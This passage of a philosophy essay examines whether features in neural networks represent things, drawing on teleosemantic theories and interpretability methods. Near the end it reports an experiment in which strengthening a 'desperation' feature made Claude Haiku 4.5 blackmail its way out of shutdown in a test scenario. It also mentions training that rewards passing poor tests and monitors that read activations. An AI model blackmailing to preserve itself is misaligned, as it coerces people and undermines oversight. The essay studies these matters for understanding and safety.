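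The snow unit meets Shea's condition with "wolf" as its content, since the chance of a wolf is 95 per cent when the unit is active and 5 per cent when it is not. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes a case that the condition would exclude. Suppose that toads always have prey in front of them and flick out their tongues at random. The flicks succeed because prey is there, but Collier denies that the toads represent prey. Shea would agree, because prey is no more likely when the state that triggers a flick is present. Millikan might well agree too, since she requires a producer to be able to detect what it represents. The Watt governor satisfies every version of the constraint, because the engine's speed causes the height of the arms and the height reliably indicates the speed.

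Combining Neander's requirement with the success-side constraint is much more restrictive. The snow unit would then represent nothing, because snow causes its activity without contributing to success, while the wolf contributes to success without causing the activity. But suppose the unit responded to paw prints instead, with the same weights and the same proportions of wolves and dogs. Wolves cause their paw prints, so this unit could represent a wolf. It would be strange for one unit to represent a wolf and the other nothing when the classifier uses both in exactly the same way.

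### Things that cannot be causes

Millikan's main objection to the input-side constraint is that a true representation need not be caused by what it represents. For example, tomorrow's rain can't cause today's belief that it will rain tomorrow. Neander can answer that her theory covers only sensory perception. Shea's version needs no such limit, because a state can correlate with a future event when both have a common cause. For instance, a state that makes a bird fly south when the days shorten in September can correlate with the cold in December, because the Earth's movement around the sun causes both the shorter days and the cold.

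The objection matters for language models because they are trained to predict the next token. Suppose a state in the middle of a model raises the probability of "Bridge" after "the Golden Gate". If the state represents anything, a natural candidate is that "Bridge" is the next token. But the model has received only the earlier tokens, so the next one did not cause the state. A strict causal requirement would therefore rule out the content that even sceptics about language models find easiest to accept. A correlational requirement would allow it, because the writer's decision to mention the bridge caused both the earlier words and the next one.

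### The distality problem

Even when the represented thing causes a state, nearer things cause it too, as the image of the horse on the retina did. Philosophers call this the distality problem, and it also affects Neander's theory. When a worm crawls past a toad, T5-2 cells fire in the toad's midbrain. Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the toad's visual system has the function of making these cells fire in response to worms, and also the function of making them fire in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. Without some further principle, the theory therefore implies that the firing represents both the worm and the pattern.

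Measuring information doesn't help. If a worm affects the cells only by way of the retina, a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that the cells carry at least as much information about the retina as about the worm. The wolf classifier illustrates this. Half of its 1,000 training photographs have a large white area, and the snow unit is active on exactly those. Its activity therefore carries one bit of information about the white area, which is the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. About the animal, it carries only

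1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits,

because 5 per cent of the time the animal is not the one we would expect. A theory that chose whatever a state carries most information about would never prefer the animal to the pixels.

Neander's solution is a distality principle. When a system has the function of responding to one thing by responding to another, but not the reverse, its state represents the more distant thing. A toad responds to worms by responding to patterns on its retina, but it doesn't respond to those patterns by responding to worms, so its state represents the worms.

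This principle depends on the order of means and ends, not on amounts of information, so the inequality does not refute it. Martínez objects that the principle fits badly with the rest of the theory. Neander decides between "worm" and "small, long, moving thing" by asking what a toad can tell apart. But if we ask the same about worms and retinal patterns, the answer seems to favour the patterns, or even the activity of nerve cells closer to the eye.

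The principle can also imply that a state represents something too far back in the chain of causes. Garson reports an example of Schulte's in which certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at red ones because toads need potassium. The toads respond to potassium by responding to red, so the principle implies that their state represents potassium. But Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible properties.

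Schulte's alternative relies on his requirement of perceptual constancy, because a state that tracks an object through changing images has no single image as its normal cause. A long list of images joined by "or" could still be the normal cause, so Schulte adds that the content must be the least disjunctive normal cause. To exclude the potassium, he also requires the content to be the nearest of the causes that remain.

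Garson finds the rule against disjunctions ad hoc and prefers a solution that Dretske published in 1986. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one produces the same inner state. The snake is present every time, but neither the image nor the rattle has to be. If the rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, then no fixed list of stimuli can be the content, because the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs it learns. Dretske accepted that if an organism has only one way of detecting something, as a bacterium with a magnetosome does, it has no clear capacity to misrepresent that thing.

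By Dretske's standard, nothing determines whether the snow unit represents snow or white pixels, because the unit has only one way of detecting snow. A classifier that recognises wolves by any two of ears, muzzle and eyes does better, but its list of cues is fixed when training ends. But if a user tells a language model that "the old lady" will mean the Golden Gate Bridge, the model can use the phrase that way for the rest of the conversation. If the bridge feature also became active on the phrase, the model would have something like the rat's ability to learn new signs.

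### Two contents for one state

Collier thinks the toad's state has two contents. On this view, a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with, whether or not that thing causes it. T5-2 cells have the function of covarying with both worm-shaped things and prey. The content "worm-shaped" helps explain how the toad's visual circuit works, and the content "prey" explains why snapping is appropriate. When a toad snaps at a distasteful red earthworm because it has the right shape, its state correctly represents the earthworm as worm-shaped but misrepresents it as prey.

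The same treatment suits the snow unit. "White area" helps explain how the unit works, and "wolf" helps explain why its activity should lead to the answer "wolf". This treatment also avoids the odd result about paw prints. But Collier's proposal adds contents instead of removing them, and covariation is so common that nearly all the restrictions on content have to come from functions, as in Millikan's theory.

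Using causes to restrict what a network represents therefore raises a problem whether we favor near or far causes. If we favor near causes, image classifiers represent pixels and language models represent tokens. They then almost never misrepresent, since a state is seldom wrong about the pixels or tokens that have just triggered it. If we favor far causes, we need a further principle to determine how far back in the causal chain to go. Neander, Schulte and Dretske each offer one, and their principles can assign different contents to the same state. Whichever we choose, the content depends on that principle at least as much as on the causal requirement.

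### From tokens to the world

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistical patterns in their signals, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it seems its signal "coconut" cannot be about coconuts. The same seems true of a language model and its tokens.

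In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) answer that a model is causally connected to coconuts through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. In the final version (2026), they set two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must have a suitable causal or informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

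The reply about uranium is convincing, but it makes the causal condition very easy to meet, because almost everything people write about has left some trace in what they write. If these long causal chains count, the condition excludes very little in a language model. Ruling them out would exclude much of what people think about. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the causal condition the easier one to satisfy.

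An indirect connection also doesn't settle which thing a state is about. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor guide to whether there is a coconut nearby. The Golden Gate Bridge feature correlates with passages about the bridge, not with the bridge being in view. Its content may be something like "this passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge", which is about both a text and a bridge. The choice between text and world is sharper for a state that encodes a supposed fact, as in the example of Poland's capital.

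### What pretraining selects for

The argument that a pretrained model represents only text rests on the loss, which depends only on the tokens in the training passages. Titus (2024) develops this argument in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* using her Functioning Criterion, which says that a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its states help causally explain how it functions and behaves. Carrying information about meanings isn't enough, because words with related meanings tend to occur together, and a system that tracked only those patterns would carry that information too.

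One of Titus's examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in word vectors, where the average vector for the description is closer to the vector for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank teller". Bhatia took this as evidence that similar vectors might underlie human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur more often near the word "feminist", so we needn't suppose that the vectors represent what a feminist is.

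This reply works well for word vectors. It is weaker for larger models, because tracking something in the world may be the best way to predict which words occur together. Titus accepts that experiments on a model's inner workings could show this, but did not consider the experiments available in 2023 strong evidence. Her criterion is also meant for understanding, which requires more than Millikan requires of a representation.

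In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model could presumably learn to predict that language well, so successful prediction doesn't require functions that involve the world. A model of English could still have such functions, because facts about the world helped produce the patterns in English text but not those in the artificial language. If content depends on history, similar training procedures can give states different contents.

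Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can select for states that track the world because there are many more descriptions of facts than there are facts. Suppose a body of text states the capitals of 200 countries, each in 500 different wordings. A model could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or store 200 country-capital pairs and 500 wordings, a total of 700 items. Training on a large and varied body of text should favour the more compact method.

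Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they switched a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. So the model uses these states, and they plausibly persisted in training because they helped it predict legal moves.

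This is good evidence against the view that prediction produces only a record of which tokens go together, but it is less clear that the states are about something outside the text. In Othello, the list of moves and the rules determine the whole position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the transcript. The locations of cities are different, because no list of sentences guarantees where Warsaw is. But in the capitals example, the 200 pairs that make prediction easiest are the ones writers believed, whether or not they were true. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining can produce content about the world in limited domains.

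Grindrod doubts even that, but still thinks a model's sentences can have meaning. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished people who know a named thing directly, and can add to the community's information about it, from people who only rely on that information when they use the name. Everyone alive is in the second group for the name "Aristotle", and a language model could be in it for every name. On Millikan's account of language, words have functions because speakers and hearers have kept reproducing them for certain purposes, and Grindrod suggests that a model's words can continue this history. If so, "Aristotle" in the model's output could refer to Aristotle even if no activation inside the model did.

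### Structural correspondence

A model can also be connected with the world by structure instead of causes. A structural correspondence matches items inside a system with items outside it so that relations among the inner items mirror those among the outer ones, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places are more strongly connected to each other, and according to some models of navigation, the rat uses these connections to find a short route.

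Such correspondences are very common, so theorists usually require the system to exploit them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* splits this requirement into two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the inner relation, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the outer one. If the colours of a person's neurons happened to mirror something in the world, they would fail the first condition, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.

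There is some evidence of sensitivity in language models. Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, certain layers add a particular vector to the activations. Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". Often the right city rose in rank but did not become the model's answer, and in 37 per cent of cases the vector had no effect.

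Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's success depends on a correspondence with geography. They trained probes to read a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations, then pushed the activations away from the values matching the true location. The model became much worse at naming the country a city was in. But they did not compare this effect with that of disrupting a correspondence with patterns of word use. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models they studied had only been pretrained, and the success of such models should arguably depend on how probable an answer is in text.

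A better experiment would separately strengthen the activations' correspondence with the world and their correspondence with word use. The two can differ because "Australia", for example, may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If bringing the activations closer to the real capitals improved the model's performance more than bringing them closer to word use, the model would be relying on a correspondence with the world. Performance would mean predicting likely text for a model with only pretraining, but it could mean giving true answers for a model trained on human feedback. So the same inner structure could represent the world in one model and word use in another.

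### Human feedback, checkable tasks and images

Coelho Mollo and Millière's strongest case concerns models trained on human feedback. Suppose judges choose the more accurate answer from each pair, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. States that help the model give accurate answers persist because they carry information about the facts. That gives them the function of carrying this information, and they can misrepresent the facts when the model makes something up.

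Grindrod objects that this further training is too small a part of training to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since pretraining accounts for most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. That seems right, since simple animals can have states with content. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they also observe that further training has become increasingly central to what models can do, so Grindrod's premise is weaker than it was.

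Their argument has an odd consequence, which they accept. If a model with only pretraining happened to end up with the same weights as one that had also learned from feedback, it would be like Swampman in one respect, because it would lack whatever content the other model's states got from feedback. For the same reason, feedback on accuracy should give new content only to the features that training kept or changed because they helped with accuracy.

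Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model trained in this way is connected to the world only through the people who judge it. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from cases of animals that evolved to feed and flee, which deal with the world directly. A judge's approval is the immediate cause of a reward, as the label was for the wolf classifier. But whether the model's states track the facts depends on whether the facts usually explain that approval. A sniffer dog, for example, gets its treat when its handler thinks it has found explosives, and we don't conclude that the dog is tracking the handler's opinion. Where judges can't tell which answer is true, training may select for states that track what sounds convincing.

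Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. No one has to approve each answer, so Cojocariu's objection has less force. The states that training keeps may have the function of tracking how code will behave when it runs, rather than how people usually write. But if the tests are poor, the states may instead track what passes the tests. Arithmetic raises a different problem because numbers don't cause anything. Training on sums with checked answers is an excellent way to give states the function of tracking numbers, but these states would have no content under a strict causal constraint, even though their function is unusually clear.

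Images have a more direct causal link to the things they show than text has to the things it describes, since light from a dog helps produce a photograph of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière still doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, represents anything beyond the pictures and captions, because its training rewarded only correct matches. Their doubt is hard to reconcile with what they say about pretraining on text. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves in Othello, tracking dogs should be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions that mention them.

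Their argument is stronger for robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights. Connecting the model to a body therefore gives its states no new functions. RT-2's developers, by contrast, trained it further to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. States that help such a robot pick up a cup can acquire functions that concern the cup.

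Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest in their post that models may have contents that match no human concept, because their training rewards them for such different things. A state could track a condition that matters for prediction or reward but has no English word. Any label researchers gave the state would then be an approximation, even if its content were definite.

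## What interpretability researchers count as a representation

Researchers who label a network's features also differ over what it takes for a feature to represent something. Some use "represent" to mean only that they can read a property of the input off the network's activations, and others mean that the network relies on that property to produce its output. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort such meanings into three levels, drawing on neuroscience, philosophy and computer science.

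### Information, usability and use

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so any activation that varies with the input represents the input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if carrying information were enough for representation, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world.

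Level 1 does not allow for misrepresentation, though. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach to the left for things on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, but its states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, so at Level 1 they don't count as misrepresentations.

At Level 2, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later processing could use. The retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but only a complicated calculation could extract it. Later stages of vision rearrange the information so that a simple weighted sum can extract it. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does.

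Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representation and which they used in their publications. Some visitors used a higher level in their thinking than in their publications, but none did the reverse. The poll was informal, but the result makes sense if evidence of use is harder to get than evidence of information.

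The main methods of interpretability research provide evidence at different levels:

| Method | What researchers do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a small model to read a property off the activations | 2 if the probe is simple, otherwise 1 |
| Similarity analysis | Check whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike | 2 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, and label each direction by what activates it | 1 or 2 |
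| Ablation | Remove a feature or set it to a neutral value | 3 |
| Patching | Replace an activation with one from another input | 3 |
| Steering | Strengthen or weaken a feature | 3 |

A probe's complexity matters because a powerful enough probe could recognise objects from raw pixels, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. Even with simple probes, researchers disagree about what success shows. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they have taken it as evidence of the quality of a network's representations, how readable the information is, and how easily it can be extracted.

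Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. Their sparse format reflects a guess about what later layers can use, which suggests Level 2, but researchers label each dictionary item by what activates it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore treat both the dictionaries and the automatic descriptions of their items only as evidence of correlation.

### The use-side constraint

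Level 3 corresponds to the use-side constraint, which requires a state to be a cause of what the system does next. Ablation, patching and steering test this directly, because they change the state while keeping the input fixed. If the output changes, the state can affect it. If the output stays the same, the state might still be a cause, because another state may be enough to produce the same output. For example, if two snow units have equal activations and a later unit takes the maximum of the two, removing either snow unit makes no difference, but removing both does.

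The constraint could apply to each occurrence of a state or to kinds of state. If it applied to each occurrence, a honeybee's dance in an empty hive would represent nothing, because it guides no flights. It seems better to apply the constraint to kinds, because dances of that kind do guide flights.

On this reading, the use-side constraint adds little to Millikan's criterion, because a kind of state that had never affected anything could not have helped a consumer do its job. But Millikan also requires the state to have a function, which the constraint does not. A weight that has barely moved from its random starting value has no function, and neither does the activation it helps produce, but both may affect the network's output. Such an activation can satisfy the constraint without being a representation on Millikan's theory.

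### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers' conditions for representation are often too vague for an experimenter to test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned three common ones into experiments. A network's activations represent a property of its inputs if:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
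- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we know the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new inputs cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the photographs show wolves, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that predicts the animal from the snow unit with an average loss of 0.4 bits therefore shows that the unit carries at least 0.6 bits about the animal.

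Testing whether a network uses information about a property requires an ablation that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain, while leaving what probes can read about other properties almost unchanged. A probe is plausible if it is a reasonable stand-in for how later layers might extract the information. If the ablation makes the network's output worse, the network was using the information.

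Harding illustrates the second condition with BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences. Given "The man with the children … at us", BERT assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Removing the information about which nouns are singular from BERT's activations might eliminate this difference. But if the removal also damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, we could not conclude that BERT had relied on the information about singular nouns.

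To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the activation instead of removing information from it. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. We change the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

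In the wolf classifier, this test favours "wolf" over "snow" as the content of the snow unit, because making the unit accurate about wolves improves the output, while making it accurate about snow can make the output worse. For a dog on snow, changing the unit from 1 to 0 makes it accurate about wolves and lowers the loss from 3.00 to 0.69. For a wolf on white sand, the same change makes it accurate about snow but raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.69.

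However, neither change strictly meets Harding's conditions. The unit's activation is a single number that carries information about both snow and wolves, so we cannot change what it carries about one while preserving what it carries about the other. Harding accepts that real experiments will only approximate the ideal ones. In a large network, two properties often have separate directions, so a researcher can change the information about one and mostly preserve the information about the other. But when two properties share a direction completely, no intervention on the activations can separate them.

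The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. The classifier's average loss over all 1,000 photographs is about 0.45. If we set the snow unit to 0, the classifier gives every photograph a probability of 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. If we set the unit to its average value of 0.5, the classifier gives every photograph a probability of about 0.81 and the loss rises to 0.94. Both changes remove all the information that the unit carried. The second adds a further 0.25 to the loss because the final step receives a value that never occurred in training, so the whole increase overstates how much the classifier used the information.

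Harding intended the framework to suit both producer-focused teleosemantic theories, like Neander's, and consumer-focused ones, like Millikan's. But for Harding, a task is just a set of inputs with a measure of how good the outputs are. Someone could use the wolf classifier to find snowy photographs, treating "wolf" as a sign of snow. The snow unit would then pass the tests for information and use with "snow" as the property, although training never rewarded the network for finding snow. To apply the framework to Millikan's theory, we would have to choose the task that explains why training kept the relevant weights.

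Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's criteria in their account of the field's aims. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a similar test, in which part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and removing it takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben means the kind of representation found in scientific models, such as the letter m representing mass in Newton's law of gravity, which does not depend on what the part is for.

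### Information that a network does not use

In the date-stamp version of the wolf classifier, the only unit carries information that the classifier doesn't use. The unit is active on exactly the 500 stamped photographs, so a probe can detect the stamp from it with perfect accuracy. But training has reduced the unit's weight to zero, so every photograph gets a probability of 0.5 whatever value we give the unit.

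Baker and colleagues mention a similar result in an image network trained only to name objects. Simple probes could read an object's orientation from the middle layers but not from the input or output layers. The correct name didn't depend on orientation, but the middle layers may still have used it to identify the object, so the probes alone don't show whether it had any role. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that a probe can predict a property accurately even when steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

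Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features, A and B, that looked almost the same. When researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, both features became active on the same token in the model's middle layers. Both were usually active on text about the colour green, and both raised the probability of green-related words. Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing Feature A did not change it.

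Features A and B affected different later features. Feature B was connected to features for naming colours, including one that made the model output "green". Feature A was connected to features for writing colours as codes, such as the six-character codes on web pages. So although Feature A carried information about green, the model did not use it to answer this question.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 meant that Opus always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it had only the passages that most strongly activated each feature. Adding the words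 that each feature directly promoted improved the score only to 0.446. Opus scored 0.381 with the passages and the later features that each feature affected, and 0.355 with all three kinds of information.

Ten groups is a small sample, and 0.355 is far from perfect. But researchers usually label a feature from the passages that activate it, and here using those passages to predict what the feature would do was barely better than guessing. Information about the consumer was more helpful for these features, as we would expect from Millikan's theory.

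### Changes that the content predicts

An intervention that changes behaviour is good evidence of what a state represents only if the change is the one we would expect from the proposed content. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke might stop a frog from catching prey, but this would not show that the damaged tissue represented prey. Stimulating just the right neurons, so that the frog snapped as if a worm were present, would be much better evidence.

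The early experiments on Othello-GPT met this standard. The moves a player can make depend on whose counter is on each square, so changing a square from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activations should change which moves it predicts, and it did.

Anthropic's researchers did the same with Feature A. If it represented green for writing colour codes, suppressing it should affect the model's answer to a question about codes. They asked the model for the code for green, which is 00FF00. With Feature A suppressed, the model answered 0000FF, the code for blue. Suppressing the feature had made no difference to the question about grass, but it changed this answer in the way the feature's later connections suggested. This is also a good reason to apply the use-side constraint to kinds of state rather than to single occurrences.

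"Green" alone would be too coarse a label for either feature, even though it fits what activates them. The experiments don't settle the content of Feature A, which could be, for example, "green in a colour code" or "the next characters should be 00FF00". The first describes the subject of the text and the second directs what to write, but suppressing the feature would have much the same effect in either case. Feature A may be a pushmi-pullyu representation, which does both.

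### Yetman's case against look-up tables

Some sceptics say that language models don't need representations because they retrieve patterns stored during training. A look-up table lists inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 13. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models at least sometimes do something different. On Yetman's account, a system's state represents a property if:

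- the state carries information about the property;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables behaviour related to the property that holds up when conditions change slightly; and
- the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, but does not insist that every representation meets them all. Unlike Harding's conditions, they do not depend on a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, so it would be odd to say that the map represents Toronto only relative to one journey.

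Yetman's main evidence against the look-up view is that Othello-GPT generalises. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one version on games with a quarter of the possible lines of play missing, then tested it on unrestricted games. An exact look-up table could not have contained the missing games, but this version still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for the best ordinary version.

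Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour names paired with numerical colour codes, then tested it on colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations among the colours, the figure was 36 per cent. When they paired names and codes at random, it fell to 13 per cent.

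A sceptic might say that language models use a looser kind of look-up table that groups similar inputs and gives them similar outputs. Yetman replies that these groups represent features of the input. That seems right by Yetman's conditions, but it leaves only the exact look-up table as a clear alternative to representation. Few people would now defend the view that language models are exact look-up tables, so the argument works better as a refutation of crude scepticism than as a way to identify which states represent. Yetman also grants that tests of generalisation give suggestive but not decisive evidence, which is why interventions matter.

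Yetman rejects Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, and with it the idea that correct representation explains success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. A teleosemanticist can answer that the map has its content because people made it to navigate and kept using it to do so successfully. A network has no independent mapmaker inside it. If a layer consistently read a state "upside down" and this raised the loss, training would change the state or the layer until they suited each other. The state's content would then depend on how the layer had come to read it.

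### Interpretable features in random networks

If interpretable features are a sign of learned functions, they should be rare in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions. One had the random weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

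The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to use it to distinguish tokens that had activated the feature from tokens that had not. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random versions were similar, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

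This is probably because a random network still gives each token its own consistent vector and passes some of that information forward, so an item can respond to a single word and get an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, items became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers dealt with more abstract properties.

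For a teleosemanticist, an item from an untrained network represents nothing, however well its description fits. Training selected none of the network's weights for their effects, and the network predicts text too badly for there to be any success to explain. In the versions that kept the trained embeddings, an embedding might keep the content it had in the original model, as a word2vec vector can after people throw away the vectors that consumed it. But random weights produced the states in the later layers, so those states have no such history.

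This result shows that an item can score high for interpretability without having any function. It does not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless. In a chess study that Heap and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Researchers can partly guard against misleading scores by also running every measurement on a random version of the same network, as Heap and colleagues recommend. If an item scores equally well in both versions, its score gives no reason to think that training put it there.

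### The dispute over convergence

Huh and colleagues use similarity analysis to argue that models are converging on one picture of reality. For each model, researchers record how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the resulting tables across models. Huh and colleagues found that the tables became more alike as models grew and performed better, even when one model handled text and the other images.

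But tables can match for reasons that have nothing to do with the inputs. Suppose two networks have completely random and unrelated activations. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each input will seem similar to itself and to nothing else. This is true of both networks, so their tables will look alike. With n inputs and d neurons in each network, the cosine similarity of the two tables is roughly

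d/(d + n).

For 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.09 with 100 neurons and 0.91 with 10,000. We could mistake this rise for convergence, although only the size of the networks has changed.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected the reported convergence for accidental similarities, but Landau and Keren report that some more modest, local similarities remained. Gröger and colleagues call the view that these support "Aristotelian", in contrast to the "Platonic" hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. Models may share some local structure that helps with their tasks without approaching a single picture of reality.

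Even the similarities that survive are only Level 2 evidence, because they show how activations are arranged and not what later layers do with them. In a method called stitching, researchers feed one model's activations into the later layers of another and measure how well the combination performs. If it still performs well, the second model's later layers can use the first model's states. This is more relevant to Millikan's theory because it compares states by what a consumer can do with them. It would still not show whether the two models represent the world or only share a way of encoding text.

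### What interventions leave open about function

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to argue that interpretability researchers often draw causal conclusions that go beyond their evidence. In their example, a probe can predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.

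If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. But the model may have other mechanisms of refusal, and the result may not hold for new prompts designed to get round its safeguards. It is harder to determine what change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered, and even that finding might not generalise to other requests.

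These questions are all about the finished network. The answers would be the same for a network that had acquired identical weights by chance, although on Millikan's theory its states would have no functions. An intervention can show that a state has an effect, but not that training kept the weights that produce the state because of that effect.

Anthropic's experiments on "desperation" show that features with similar labels can affect behaviour differently. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. When the researchers strengthened one feature related to desperation, the model resorted to blackmail. Other features with similar labels did not have this effect. The researchers interpret the effective feature as being about acting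 on desperation, and another as being about describing a willingness to act.

This is good evidence that the feature can cause blackmail, but it doesn't show that causing blackmail is its function. Training may have kept the feature because it helped the model predict what desperate characters do in stories, and its effect on an assistant's behaviour may be a by-product. The by-product may matter more for safety than the function does, but to know what the feature represents, we need to know which of its effects explain why training kept it.

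To find out, we would have to intervene on training, not the finished network. Suppose we retrain the wolf classifier from the same starting point, with snow in 250 photographs of each animal. The average push on the snow unit's weight is now towards zero, so the connection doesn't develop. Comparing the two runs shows that the connection exists in the original because snow was correlated with wolves in the training photographs. Retraining a large language model for every feature would be far too expensive, but researchers could do it with small models.

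### The reply that a predictive label is enough

Many interpretability researchers could say they don't need to know whether a feature represents anything in a philosopher's sense, because a label for it is good if it helps them predict or change what a model does.

The field has been moving in this practical direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and check progress empirically. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to describing models at different levels of abstraction and to work that could improve safety immediately or within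 6 to 18 months.

Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what they write. A monitor that reads activations could help, and it only needs a signal that correlates with bad behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of a security system that identifies people by their brain activity. The system can work without anyone knowing what that activity represents to the brain.

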